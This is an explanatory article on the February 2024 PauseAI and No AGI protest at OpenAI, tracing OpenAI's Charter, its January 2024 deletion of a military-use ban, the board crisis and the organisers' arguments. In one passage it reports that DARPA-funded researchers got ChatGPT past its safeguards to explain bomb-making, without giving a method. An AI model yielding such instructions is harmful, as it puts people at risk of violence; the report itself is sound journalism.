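# The February 2024 protest at OpenAI's headquarters over its military-use policy

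## OpenAI, PauseAI and No AGI before the protest

On Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as its employees were leaving work. Two activist groups, PauseAI US and No AGI, organised the demonstration. VentureBeat, which interviewed both organisers, reported that they demanded OpenAI stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and stay out of military work. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The demand about military work was new. A month earlier, The Intercept (2024) had reported that OpenAI had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy.

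### OpenAI, its Charter and its usage policy

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, placing a for-profit company with capped investor returns under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* presented this "capped-profit model" as supporting the company's commitment to safety. Microsoft was the largest outside investor, and *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) put its stake in the for-profit arm at 49 percent. By early 2024 OpenAI was selling access to its models through ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other firms build the models into their own software.

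Two of the company's documents matter for the later argument about the protest, and they differ in whose conduct they govern.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out its aims and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Its most specific commitment is that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The Charter contains no rule about armed forces, though someone could interpret the clause on harm to humanity as covering weapons work.

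OpenAI's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its services. The rules can be quite detailed. For example, a 2025 version bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, housing and law enforcement without human review. OpenAI rewrites the policy fairly often. The changelog in *Usage policies* (2025) has entries for February 2023, January 2024, and January and October 2025.

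The Charter had a firmer standing inside OpenAI than the usage policy, at least on paper, because the company counted preserving the Charter's principles among the board's fundamental responsibilities. The Charter is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, whereas the usage policy sets out what customers may do, so outsiders can only infer from a change to the policy what the company itself is now willing to do. Early materials for the February protest confused the two documents. Holly Elmore, the protest's lead organiser, corrected the error before the event and wrote the day after it that the Charter was OpenAI's "actual guiding document" and that a change to the usage policy was much less serious.

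OpenAI has since added another statement of principles, *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) listed five, including "adaptability", and promised openness about when, how and why the company's operating principles change.

### The board crisis of November 2023

The organisers' second grievance about OpenAI's assurances was less than three months old. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it cited no particular incident. Four days later the company announced an agreement in principle to bring him back under a new board, as PBS (2023) reported. He formally returned on 29 November. Of the four directors named in the dismissal notice, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and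 Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, became the third member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of the events, and the board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

Elmore took the episode as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards did not bind it. She told VentureBeat that Altman had bragged in June that the board could fire him, and in November "they couldn't fire him". This is slightly simplified, since the board did fire him but could not make the decision last. It was also unclear whether the directors had acted over safety. In an interview before the protest, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore said that the affair would have been perfect material for a protest if she had known what happened, but that she could not tell whether it was exactly what she wanted or the opposite.

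### The demand for a pause

The wish to halt AGI development comes from worry about existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. Researchers had discussed this risk for years, mostly among themselves. It reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter.

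The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. The letter explicitly did not call for a stop to AI development in general, only to the race toward larger and less predictable models. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, among them OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's counter now shows 31,810 signatures,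 fewer than the "over 33,000" that the protest's organisers cited in February 2024.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, two months after the letter, putting his job on hold to do so. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traced the group's name to the letter and reported that the Future of Life Institute had since become its largest single funder. PauseAI departed from the signatories' first request by asking governments to stop development for as long as safety required.

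In a press release for a May protest at Microsoft's Brussels offices, PauseAI (2023) argued that superhuman AI might end humanity. It noted that the heads of AI companies had said so too, and quoted Altman calling it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. PauseAI argued that the companies were still racing each other, and that each had reason to put capability ahead of safety. Since none would voluntarily give up its competitive position, it said, governments would have to impose a pause. PauseAI called for an international summit because it believed individual governments also had a competitive reason not to pause first. For a London protest in June, PauseAI (2023) could also cite a new one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of scientists.

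The movement spent the rest of 2023 demonstrating, usually in small numbers. These were the main protests on the list that PauseAI kept on its website:

| Date (2023) | Place | Target or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May | London | Google DeepMind |
| 20 May | San Francisco | OpenAI |
| 23 May | Brussels | Microsoft |
| 3 June | New York | United Nations building |
| 8 June | London | Parliament Square |
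| 29 June | London | The UK government's Office for AI |
| 29 September | San Francisco | Meta (not officially a PauseAI event) |
| 21 October | Seven locations worldwide | The coming UK AI Safety Summit |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park, UK | The AI Safety Summit itself |

PauseAI's *About Us* describes the Brussels protest as the group's first public action, but its list of protests has two earlier entries, one of them at OpenAI. The February 2024 protest was therefore not the first that the movement counted at the company.

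In May, PauseAI had asked for the kind of summit that the British government later convened at Bletchley Park. PauseAI (2023) then urged the summit's delegates to put safety before economic growth, and asked companies that felt trapped in a race to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Elmore organised the Meta protest and the San Francisco part of the October one. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She had learned about AI risk during her years in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, but she did not work on the subject until April 2023. The polling that followed the open letter changed her mind. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would not understand the issue and that politicians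 would think them crazy for raising it, but the polls showed strong support for regulation. Elmore expected others in the field to turn to public campaigning. When few did, she set up PauseAI US, separately from the Dutch group. She has insisted that it is not an EA organisation and does not answer to the EA community, though she counted herself a member of that community.

Elmore used "pause" to mean an indefinite, global stop to training models with significantly more resources than the existing ones had needed, ideally under a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation. She would stop campaigning if researchers solved the safety problem, but she thought that they might never solve it and that humanity might then have to do without the technology.

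Many people who shared Elmore's fears disagreed with her plan, often over timing. Some preferred what she called a "surgical" pause, a term she credited to the writer Scott Alexander, in which development continues while it still teaches researchers something useful and stops just before it becomes dangerous. Elmore answered that nobody knows where that point lies, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She added that governments move slowly, so campaigners have to start asking well before they need the result. Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher whom a commenter quoted beneath Elmore's forum post, objected that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up political capital and spoil the chance of a later pause that would matter more. He was more favorable to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore replied that support for a pause would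 grow as people got used to the idea, though in early 2024 there was little evidence to test that prediction.

Elmore took one technical objection more seriously, which was that programmers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power during a pause. Once the pause ended, developers could train a model far beyond anything researchers had studied, so the pause would have caused the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. Elmore doubted that the jump would be large, because if nobody were training huge models, demand for the chips would be much lower and fewer people would work on the algorithms. She accepted that limits on computing power would become harder to enforce each year, and that a law would also have to require monitoring of progress in algorithms.

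Her first two protests also influenced her decision to go to OpenAI next. About 25 people came to the one at Meta, which opposed the company's release of its language models for anyone to download, and she could barely handle the press interest. The October event, with matching orange shirts and a message about a summit in another country, drew less coverage than she had hoped. She was unsure why, but suspected that reporters found it easier to follow a dispute between activists and a company in front of the company's own building.

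### Sam Kirchner and No AGI

No AGI was a much smaller organisation. In a statement that circulated alongside a WIRED report in November 2025, PauseAI US described No AGI as the name Sam Kirchner used to run social media accounts and organise protests before he co-founded another group, Stop AI. PauseAI US also said in the statement that it did most of the organising for the 12 February protest.

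Kirchner wanted to stop AGI development rather than pause it. "We really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place," he told VentureBeat. He suggested that researchers look instead at whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a human brain in software, because he thought it would keep human thought at the centre. His main argument was that AGI posed what he called a "psychological threat". In his view, people get much of the meaning in their lives from work, and an AGI that did everything for everyone would take that away, even if it were perfectly obedient and harmed nobody.

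PauseAI would accept AGI once someone had shown it to be safe, while No AGI rejected it altogether. This made little practical difference in February 2024, since both groups wanted OpenAI to stop and neither believed that anyone knew how to build AGI safely. But a technical breakthrough that could in principle satisfy Elmore would not answer Kirchner's objection.

The joint announcement, a copy of which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, opened with the danger of extinction and closed with the psychological threat "even if AGI doesn't kill us". To support the second argument, the organisers misquoted the Charter's definition of AGI, writing that OpenAI aimed to build systems that outperform humans at "all" economically valuable work instead of "most". The error made Kirchner's worry look closer to OpenAI's stated goal than it was, although a machine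 that outperformed people at most paid work would already raise much of the problem he described.

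## What OpenAI changed in its usage policy in January 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company rewrote the policy that day. The new version still barred customers from using OpenAI's models to harm people or develop weapons, but it no longer listed "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* made the deletion public two days later, and in the following days OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with the Pentagon.

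### The old and new wording

OpenAI's website now carries a version of the policy that took effect in November 2026, but copies of the earlier texts survive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a paper from January 2024, reproduces the relevant part of the old list in an appendix. WiredWhite's website has a copy of the January 2024 rules, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of both versions.

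| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No mention |

OpenAI slightly widened the weapons clause to cover using weapons as well as developing them. The new examples of harm also included injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of computer systems. OpenAI removed a ban on a whole field of activity, which had applied, or seemed to apply, whether or not a particular use would hurt anyone.

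The old policy listed "military and warfare" under a heading about physical harm, which made the scope of the ban unclear. It was usually read to mean that OpenAI considered all military activity high-risk, so a soldier could not use ChatGPT for anything at work. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, later described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". But the heading could also be read as limiting the ban to military activity that was likely to hurt someone.

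A ban this broad was unusual among AI companies. The appendix of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* also lists the relevant rules for Claude 2, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic prohibited customers from promoting violence and from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, but the list includes no general rule about the military. The rewrite therefore brought OpenAI's rules closer to Anthropic's.

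The old policy's ban on "high risk government decision-making" may also have mattered to the Pentagon. Its examples included law enforcement and migration, and The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) took it to cover intelligence agencies too. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) quotes a version of the newer policy in which the corresponding rule covers automated decisions that affect individuals' rights or well-being. The examples in that rule include policing and insurance but not defence.

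The new policy opened by giving customers "flexibility to use our services as you see fit", provided they obeyed the law and did no harm. Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, thought this shifted the emphasis from safety to legality. She had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about military use of language models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that much military activity, including weapons development, is lawful, so a requirement to obey the law would exclude little of it. Because language models are biased and often wrong, she also expected their use in war to make operations less precise and kill more civilians.

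Khlaaf's point about legality is weaker for weapons than for other military work, because the new policy still banned customers from developing weapons, lawfully or not. For military work that involved no weapons, OpenAI had replaced an explicit ban with a general rule against harm, and customers would have to work out what that rule excluded.

### From the rewrite to Davos

OpenAI recorded the revision on the policy page. Its changelog entry for 10 January, which OpenAI still publishes, gives the purpose as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Independent quoted a slightly different notice, in which the company called the new rules "more readable". Neither version mentions the military. The Intercept called the deletion unannounced, as did the organisers of the February protest in their announcement. They were right about the military line, although the changelog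 showed that OpenAI had revised the page.

The Intercept published its report on Friday 12 January. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, had explained by email that the company wanted "a set of universal principles" that people could easily remember and apply, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. The timing fits this explanation, because OpenAI opened a marketplace for GPTs on the day it rewrote the policy, as Business Insider's *OpenAI eases stance on the use of ChatGPT for military purposes* (2024) notes. When The Intercept asked whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say, answering only that nobody, including the military, could use the technology for the specific harms on the list.

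Felix gave a different reason in a later email, writing that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses that fitted its mission. He cited a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On 16 January The Intercept updated its article with a statement received after publication, evidently Felix's email. By then OpenAI had given a fuller version to other outlets. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* added that version on 14 January. In it, the company said it was "already working with DARPA" on tools to secure open-source software. It admitted that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the word "military" in the old policy. It said the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

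The two reasons are compatible, since a company can simplify a document and settle a policy question in the same revision. But the second explains the deletion of "military and warfare" much better than readability does. That phrase is short and easy to understand, and the new rule kept examples that are longer and harder to interpret, such as the one about unauthorized activities that violate a system's security. OpenAI seems to have offered the second reason only after The Intercept drew attention to the change.

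Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that Makanju discussed the new policy and described two projects in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. She said many people had thought the old rule would prohibit uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see in the world".

The cybersecurity project was part of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to create software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were assisting DARPA with it. OpenAI had announced its participation in August 2023, according to Stars and Stripes (2024), about five months before it changed its policy. The company has continued to count the project as military work, and its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists it first among examples of the company's existing work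 with the Pentagon.

The other project, on preventing suicide among veterans, was at a much earlier stage. Makanju said that OpenAI had been "exploring whether it can assist", and Bloomberg described initial talks with the US government. Stars and Stripes reported that the company had "teamed up with the Defense Department", which suggests a firmer arrangement than her words support. The newspaper also referred to "several ongoing initiatives" but identified only these two, and Makanju gave no further details of either. She said that the US government had not asked OpenAI to limit its cooperation with foreign militaries, but that the company was concentrating on American security agencies for now.

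The protest's organisers claimed that OpenAI would be taking the Pentagon as a client, citing a TIME report of 17 January, the day after the interview. According to Bloomberg and Stars and Stripes, Makanju described help with a competition and some exploratory talks, but neither outlet reported her saying that the Pentagon would be a client, or mentioned a contract or payment. The organisers could still fairly say that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon, because the company had said so.

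### Four uses under each text

How much the deletion mattered depends on the use in question, and on whether one reads the old ban broadly or narrowly.

| Use | Old text, broad reading | Old text, narrow reading | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Targeting aid | Not allowed | Not allowed | Unclear |
| Army paperwork | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
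| Defensive cybersecurity tool | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Using ChatGPT to help design a missile would have broken OpenAI's rules both before and after 10 January, since both versions of the policy explicitly prohibit weapons development.

A harder case is software that sorts through drone footage and tells an artillery crew where the enemy's vehicles are. The old policy clearly prohibited it because it is military and likely to get people killed. Under the new policy, whether it is allowed depends on how broadly one reads "use weapons" and "injure others". One could argue that picking out a target is part of using the weapon that hits it, or that the software only interprets images and the crew does the injuring. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* gave a real example from Ukraine, where data-analysis software alerts artillery operators to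 nearby Russian targets, letting them fire much faster.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, expected OpenAI to take advantage of this uncertainty. She told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for the company to support "operational infrastructures" as long as it avoided weapons development in a narrow sense. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, and in her view a company that contributes to the system is involved with the weapon.

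OpenAI could have replied to Suchman that its rule against harm covered targeting, but Felix had declined to say how broadly the rule applied. The company's statement to Engadget also listed "communications surveillance" among the prohibited uses, which would seem to exclude a targeting tool that works from intercepted phone calls, though not one that works from satellite photographs.

The new text was most clearly more permissive about paperwork. A supply officer who drafts a purchase order with ChatGPT harms nobody, but would have broken the old policy on a broad reading. The Intercept looked through custom versions of ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were using them to speed up paperwork. It reported this only two days after OpenAI rewrote the policy, so some of them had probably started under the old ban.

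The same permission might cover much more than purchase orders. The Information expected that the military would be able to use OpenAI's models to help analysts interpret data and to write software. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict that AI could help military leaders with budgeting or developing strategy without harming anyone. That is easy to accept for budgeting, but a strategy is usually a plan for using force, so a model that helps develop one might contribute to harm.

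The Intercept raised a more basic objection, that even peaceful tasks help an institution whose main purpose is lethality. This is an argument against any work for armed forces. OpenAI's old policy was consistent with that argument on the broad reading, but the new one was not.

The old policy was unclear about tools that repair flaws in open-source software, like those in the DARPA competition. The broad reading excluded them because the work was for a Pentagon agency, while the narrow reading allowed them because fixing code carries little risk of physical harm. OpenAI acknowledged this uncertainty in its statement, and the new policy resolved it by allowing such tools. The new policy restricted offensive tools by prohibiting "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". However, it did not specify whose authorisation counts, and a military unit that breaks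 into a foreign network usually has its own government's permission.

OpenAI's claim to have provided clarity was true of the projects it mentioned but much less true of targeting, on which the old text had been clear. If the DARPA work had been the only difficulty, OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive security. Its November 2026 policy is closer to that approach, prohibiting national security uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them.

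### Motive and enforcement

The texts show what OpenAI changed but not why. The best evidence of its motive comes from a company spokesperson, who told Business Insider that national security uses were part of the reason. The Washington Times (2024) went further, reporting that OpenAI had rewritten the rules so that its Pentagon work could proceed, amid confusion about whether that work violated them. But the article's only support is a statement OpenAI had already given to other outlets, in which the company presented the change as a clarification.

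Money is another possible motive. The Information described defence technology as a lucrative market that the narrower rule could open to OpenAI. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said that the Pentagon had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, although in November 2023 she had also told reporters that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. Microsoft already sold software to the US military. All of this gave OpenAI a reason to want military customers, but none of the January reports described a contract under negotiation. Without access to OpenAI's internal discussions, it is unclear whether the company had paid work in mind when it deleted the line.

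It is also hard to tell what the old ban had accomplished. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things human analysts had not thought of. The agency supplies maps and satellite imagery to the Pentagon and the intelligence services, so this looked like a use that OpenAI prohibited. When The Intercept asked the company about it that May, Altman referred the reporter to a spokesperson, who would not comment on Chudoba's remarks. The spokesperson sent a link to the policy when asked how OpenAI would enforce it in such a case.

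The policy gave OpenAI a lot of discretion in enforcing it. If the company discovered a violation, it "may ask you to make necessary changes", and it might suspend or close an account after repeated or serious violations. According to the changelog, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications in November 2022 and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring to detect violations.

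Several military projects at least got started while the ban was in force. OpenAI itself joined the DARPA competition, although people later disagreed about whether its rules for customers also applied to the company. Biddle later reported in *Microsoft pitched OpenAI to the Pentagon as a battlefield tool*, citing internal presentation slides, that Microsoft had proposed in 2023 that the Pentagon use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help build software for military operations. This was only a proposal, but it suggests that OpenAI's closest partner did not regard the ban as a serious obstacle. In October 2023 Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA programme manager, said that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards and got it to explain how to make a bomb. When The Washington Times asked whether DARPA had broken the rules, OpenAI replied with its general statement about clarity.

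Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw enforcement as a problem with both versions of the policy. In 2023 she had cited OpenAI's silence as an example of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". In January 2024 she called the new language vague and said it raised questions about how OpenAI would enforce it. She also criticised the timing, since the Israeli military was then using AI to choose targets in Gaza. Engadget, Business Insider and Verdict all repeated her comments to The Intercept, where Khlaaf and Suchman had also given their views, so much of the criticism in that week's press came from a single article.

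If OpenAI was not enforcing the ban, deleting it may have changed little in practice. But Suchman suggested in 2023 that even a neglected rule could matter, telling The Intercept that ethics guidelines create "hostages to fortune", statements that people can later use against whoever made them. Until OpenAI deleted the ban on 10 January, a journalist could cite it and ask the company to explain why a military project seemed to conflict with it.

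A ban can also work without enforcement if potential customers read it and decide not to ask. Makanju's comment that many people thought the old rule prohibited these uses suggests this may have happened, but contracts OpenAI lost this way would have left little or no public trace.

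## Why the organisers joined the Pentagon issue to the demand for a pause

The organisers were already planning to protest at OpenAI when the news about its usage policy and the Pentagon came out, and they added the issue to that protest. Elmore wrote on 13 February that she had planned a "generic OpenAI protest" about a month and a half ahead, which would be around the start of January, before the company rewrote the policy. She was defending herself against criticism when she wrote this, but it matches what she told The Inside View before the protest. She said then that she had meant to keep it "more general" until the news arrived. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024), Mikhail Samin reported hearing the same from other people. His report adds some support because he took part in the protest and then became one of the harshest critics of its message.

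### The big ask and the small ask

Elmore called the demand to pause AI the "big ask", which is the same at every PauseAI protest. The "small ask" is a narrower, topical demand, and in February it was that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. She expected most onlookers to notice only the big ask. The small ask was mainly for the press release, where it tied the protest to recent news and gave reporters a reason to write about it.

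A group with a permanent demand needs news pegs. PauseAI had been asking for a pause since the spring of 2023, so by February 2024 the demand was no longer news. OpenAI's policy change was only a month old, and many outlets had already covered it. Elmore had seen at her Meta protest how much a news peg could help. She suspected that many of the reporters who contacted her then already had things they wanted to say about Meta, and that the protest gave them a story in which to say them. They asked her about other ways the company had angered people. She concluded that an organiser has to be aware of what reporters want from an event.

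Even so, she was not enthusiastic about tying protests to the news. She told The Inside View that she had probably made a mistake by building each protest around a news peg, with a lot of documentation. She wanted events that were easy to repeat, where people could turn up with a sign and no special knowledge and go for drinks afterwards. She said the press release would lead with the military client, but the real reason for protesting at OpenAI was that it was the leading AI developer.

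The interviewer then asked what Elmore would request if someone from OpenAI's public relations staff agreed to meet her. She answered that small asks felt "very performative", because she knew the company would refuse. She said they made her look reasonable to the people around her, but only the general idea of pausing had ever brought in recruits or got anyone's attention through a newspaper article. The only small ask she could think of was that OpenAI should be more accountable for its Charter. A participant named Max asked whether rolling back the company's involvement with the Pentagon would count. Elmore first thought OpenAI could promise not to make weapons, but it had already done that. She then agreed with Max and called his idea a great suggestion. Max pointed out that the demand would be easy to explain, since OpenAI would only have to "go back to how it was a few weeks ago".

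Elmore seems to have had a target and a date first, then a news story to tie the protest to, and only then a specific demand. This is a normal way to organise a protest, but it means the organisers did not choose the demand as the most useful step toward a pause.

Elmore deliberately kept the demand for a pause simple. She had privately ranked the compromises she would welcome, such as a licensing system for AI hardware, and said she would be very happy with anything that slowed development. But she found that when she discussed such details, people thought she was campaigning for them. She thought an advocate in her position could best advance any of these compromises by asking for a full pause.

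The organisers also wanted to reach OpenAI's employees, so they scheduled the protest for 4:30 to 6 p.m., when people would be leaving work. During the board crisis, staff had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in support of Altman, and Elmore planned to use the line ironically. Her message was that if this was no longer the OpenAI they had joined, they could leave or "agitate from within". She thought a group as small as hers had more influence over staff and potential recruits than over most other things, because a job at OpenAI brought money, interesting work and admiration, and protesters might take away some of the admiration. She said she knew employees who would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma. The interviewer doubted this and thought a protest might just make employees angrier.

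The military issue probably suited an audience of OpenAI employees better than the pause did. Because they worked at a company trying to build AGI, they had presumably heard the case for stopping and not accepted it, but some might have assumed that their employer would stay out of military work. Elmore believed that staff had once voted for a Charter that ruled out such work, although the Charter contains no such rule.

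### The announcement

The organisers' joint announcement, in the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, has two main parts. One explains why they were protesting at OpenAI and does not mention the military. The organisers could have used this part unchanged for the general protest that Elmore first planned.

The organisers argued that OpenAI was trying to build an AI smarter than humans, which hundreds of scientists warned could end humanity. They said this was why more than 33,000 people had signed the open letter calling for a pause. They also cited Altman, who had told TIME that developers should hit the brakes if models were improving "in ways that we don't fully understand", and had told the Financial Times that predicting a model's capabilities was a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's employees. The organisers concluded that even OpenAI did not understand how its models improve, and that it was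 therefore time to hit the brakes.

This is a clever argument for a leaflet, because a reader who has never heard of PauseAI can accept it on Altman's authority. It goes a little further than Altman's words, since someone who cannot guess what the next model will be able to do may still know quite a lot about why models improve, for example that they get better with more data and computing power. But the failure of prediction may be enough for the safety argument, because if developers cannot tell in advance what a model will be capable of, they cannot tell whether it will be dangerous. Elmore made a similar point in her interview, saying that nobody really knew which capabilities would be signs of danger.

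The other part is headed "Join us and tell OpenAI 'Stop working with the Pentagon!'" It starts with a short account of the events of January. Errors and omissions in that account later caused a bitter dispute. It then demands that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and that it "not take any military clients". The second demand is broader, since it covers the armed forces of every country. Neither demand has an exception for cybersecurity or for preventing suicide among veterans.

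The demands are also stricter than the small ask Elmore and Max described. Both talked about rolling something back, but in the announcement, the organisers also asked OpenAI to give up its work with DARPA. OpenAI had joined DARPA's cybersecurity competition while the old ban was still in force, so it could have restored the old wording, returned to how things were a few weeks earlier, and kept working with DARPA, at least on the narrow reading of the ban.

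The organisers gave one reason for the demands: OpenAI cannot be trusted if its ethical and safety boundaries "can be revised out of convenience". The text does not mention the military again after that sentence. The next paragraph discusses the speed of AI progress and the billions of dollars behind it, then returns to the possible destruction of humanity. The last paragraph presents Kirchner's "Psychological Threat", the loss of meaning if an AGI did people's work for them.

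Three separate complaints therefore appeared under a slogan that fits only one of them. The sentence about trust connects the Pentagon to the danger of extinction, because a company that cannot be trusted should not be building something that might kill everyone. Kirchner's complaint has no such connection to the Pentagon, since OpenAI could refuse every military contract and still build a machine that did everybody's job. He does not seem to have tried to connect them, and none of the remarks VentureBeat quoted from him concern the military.

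Elmore and Kirchner held different positions on AGI but were closer on jobs. She told The Inside View that job loss was one of the issues PauseAI talked about and that people in tech could hardly believe she cared about it. She cared partly because of the suffering it would cause. She also thought that a society in upheaval, where many people no longer felt they had a stake, would be a bad place to introduce AI powerful enough to make that society's values permanent.

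### Limits that OpenAI can change

Elmore gave the fullest version of the argument about trust to VentureBeat. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," she said, and she called for external regulation. Her reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. The main limits on OpenAI are ones it created itself, such as its policies and a board with the power to dismiss the chief executive.
2. These limits gave way when they became inconvenient. Altman was back within two weeks of his dismissal in November, and in January the company deleted its ban on military uses.
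3. A limit that gives way whenever it is inconvenient does not restrain anyone.
4. OpenAI's assurances about AGI therefore do not restrain it either, and because the danger is so great, someone outside the company has to.

This argument does not depend on military work being wrong. Elmore could have made the same argument if OpenAI had quietly dropped a rule about medical advice, though fewer reporters would have covered it. This explains why she was unmoved when people told her the Pentagon projects were benign. She later wrote that whether it was bad to do cybersecurity work for the military "wasn't the crux" for her.

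The January example is the weak part of step 2, because the usage policy set limits for OpenAI's customers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, objected in the comments under Samin's post that terms of service commit users to a company and, in the vast majority of cases, don't commit the company to users. Elmore admitted that she might have treated the policy too much like a promise because she had confused it with the Charter.

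The board crisis is better evidence, since the board was supposed to restrain the company itself. A board that cannot make a dismissal last is a poor safeguard, whatever its reasons for the dismissal. Elmore therefore did not need to say that OpenAI had overridden a decision about safety, and she could not have said so, because she did not know why the directors had dismissed Altman.

Step 3 is too strong. Companies sometimes keep inconvenient promises because breaking them is embarrassing or drives away staff, and the protest was itself an attempt to impose such consequences on OpenAI. If step 3 were true, the smaller demand would also have been pointless, because OpenAI could have promised to stop working with the Pentagon and then changed its mind a month later. A more modest version avoids this problem by saying that a company keeps its own rules only while breaking them would hurt it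 more than help it, and the gains from building AGI first could be enormous. On that version, it makes sense to apply public pressure now and to ask for a law as well.

It is less clear that a law would do better. The interviewer at The Inside View asked Elmore why regulation would stop the economic incentives that had just overwhelmed OpenAI's own governance. She did not really answer. She said that some people think AI cannot be stopped while others fear that regulation would stop it forever, and that she did not know who was right. Elsewhere in the interview, she said that democratic government was the only means she would endorse for stopping AI progress.

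A law has the advantage that OpenAI cannot repeal it. However, the American government would have to pass and enforce it, and the organisers were objecting to OpenAI having part of that government, the Pentagon, as a customer. Their announcement did not discuss this difficulty. A government may regulate a technology it wants to use, as governments do with aircraft and nuclear materials, but it may also exempt itself.

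### Stopping at the first step

The organisers' other argument came up in the interview, not in the announcement. The interviewer said he was uneasy about accusing OpenAI when nobody knew what its relationship with the Pentagon was. Elmore asked whether protesters should wait until they knew for sure, given that AI companies "strategically prevent us from knowing those things". Max then gave a reason to object that would hold even if the work was exactly what OpenAI said it was.

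Max accepted that OpenAI was providing cybersecurity tools and had said it would not work on weapons, but objected that the company had shown itself willing to increase its military work unexpectedly. If nobody pushed back, OpenAI would learn that it could take another small step, and then another. Each step might look too minor to protest against, but together they could lead to weapons. Max therefore thought people should object at the start, even if the first step did no harm.

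Elmore came to use this argument herself. In the comments under Samin's post, she wrote that she had mentioned the remaining ban on weapons in some of her other communications, to ask how anyone could know that OpenAI would not remove it next. She also called the cybersecurity work "a foot in the door for more involvement with the military in the future".

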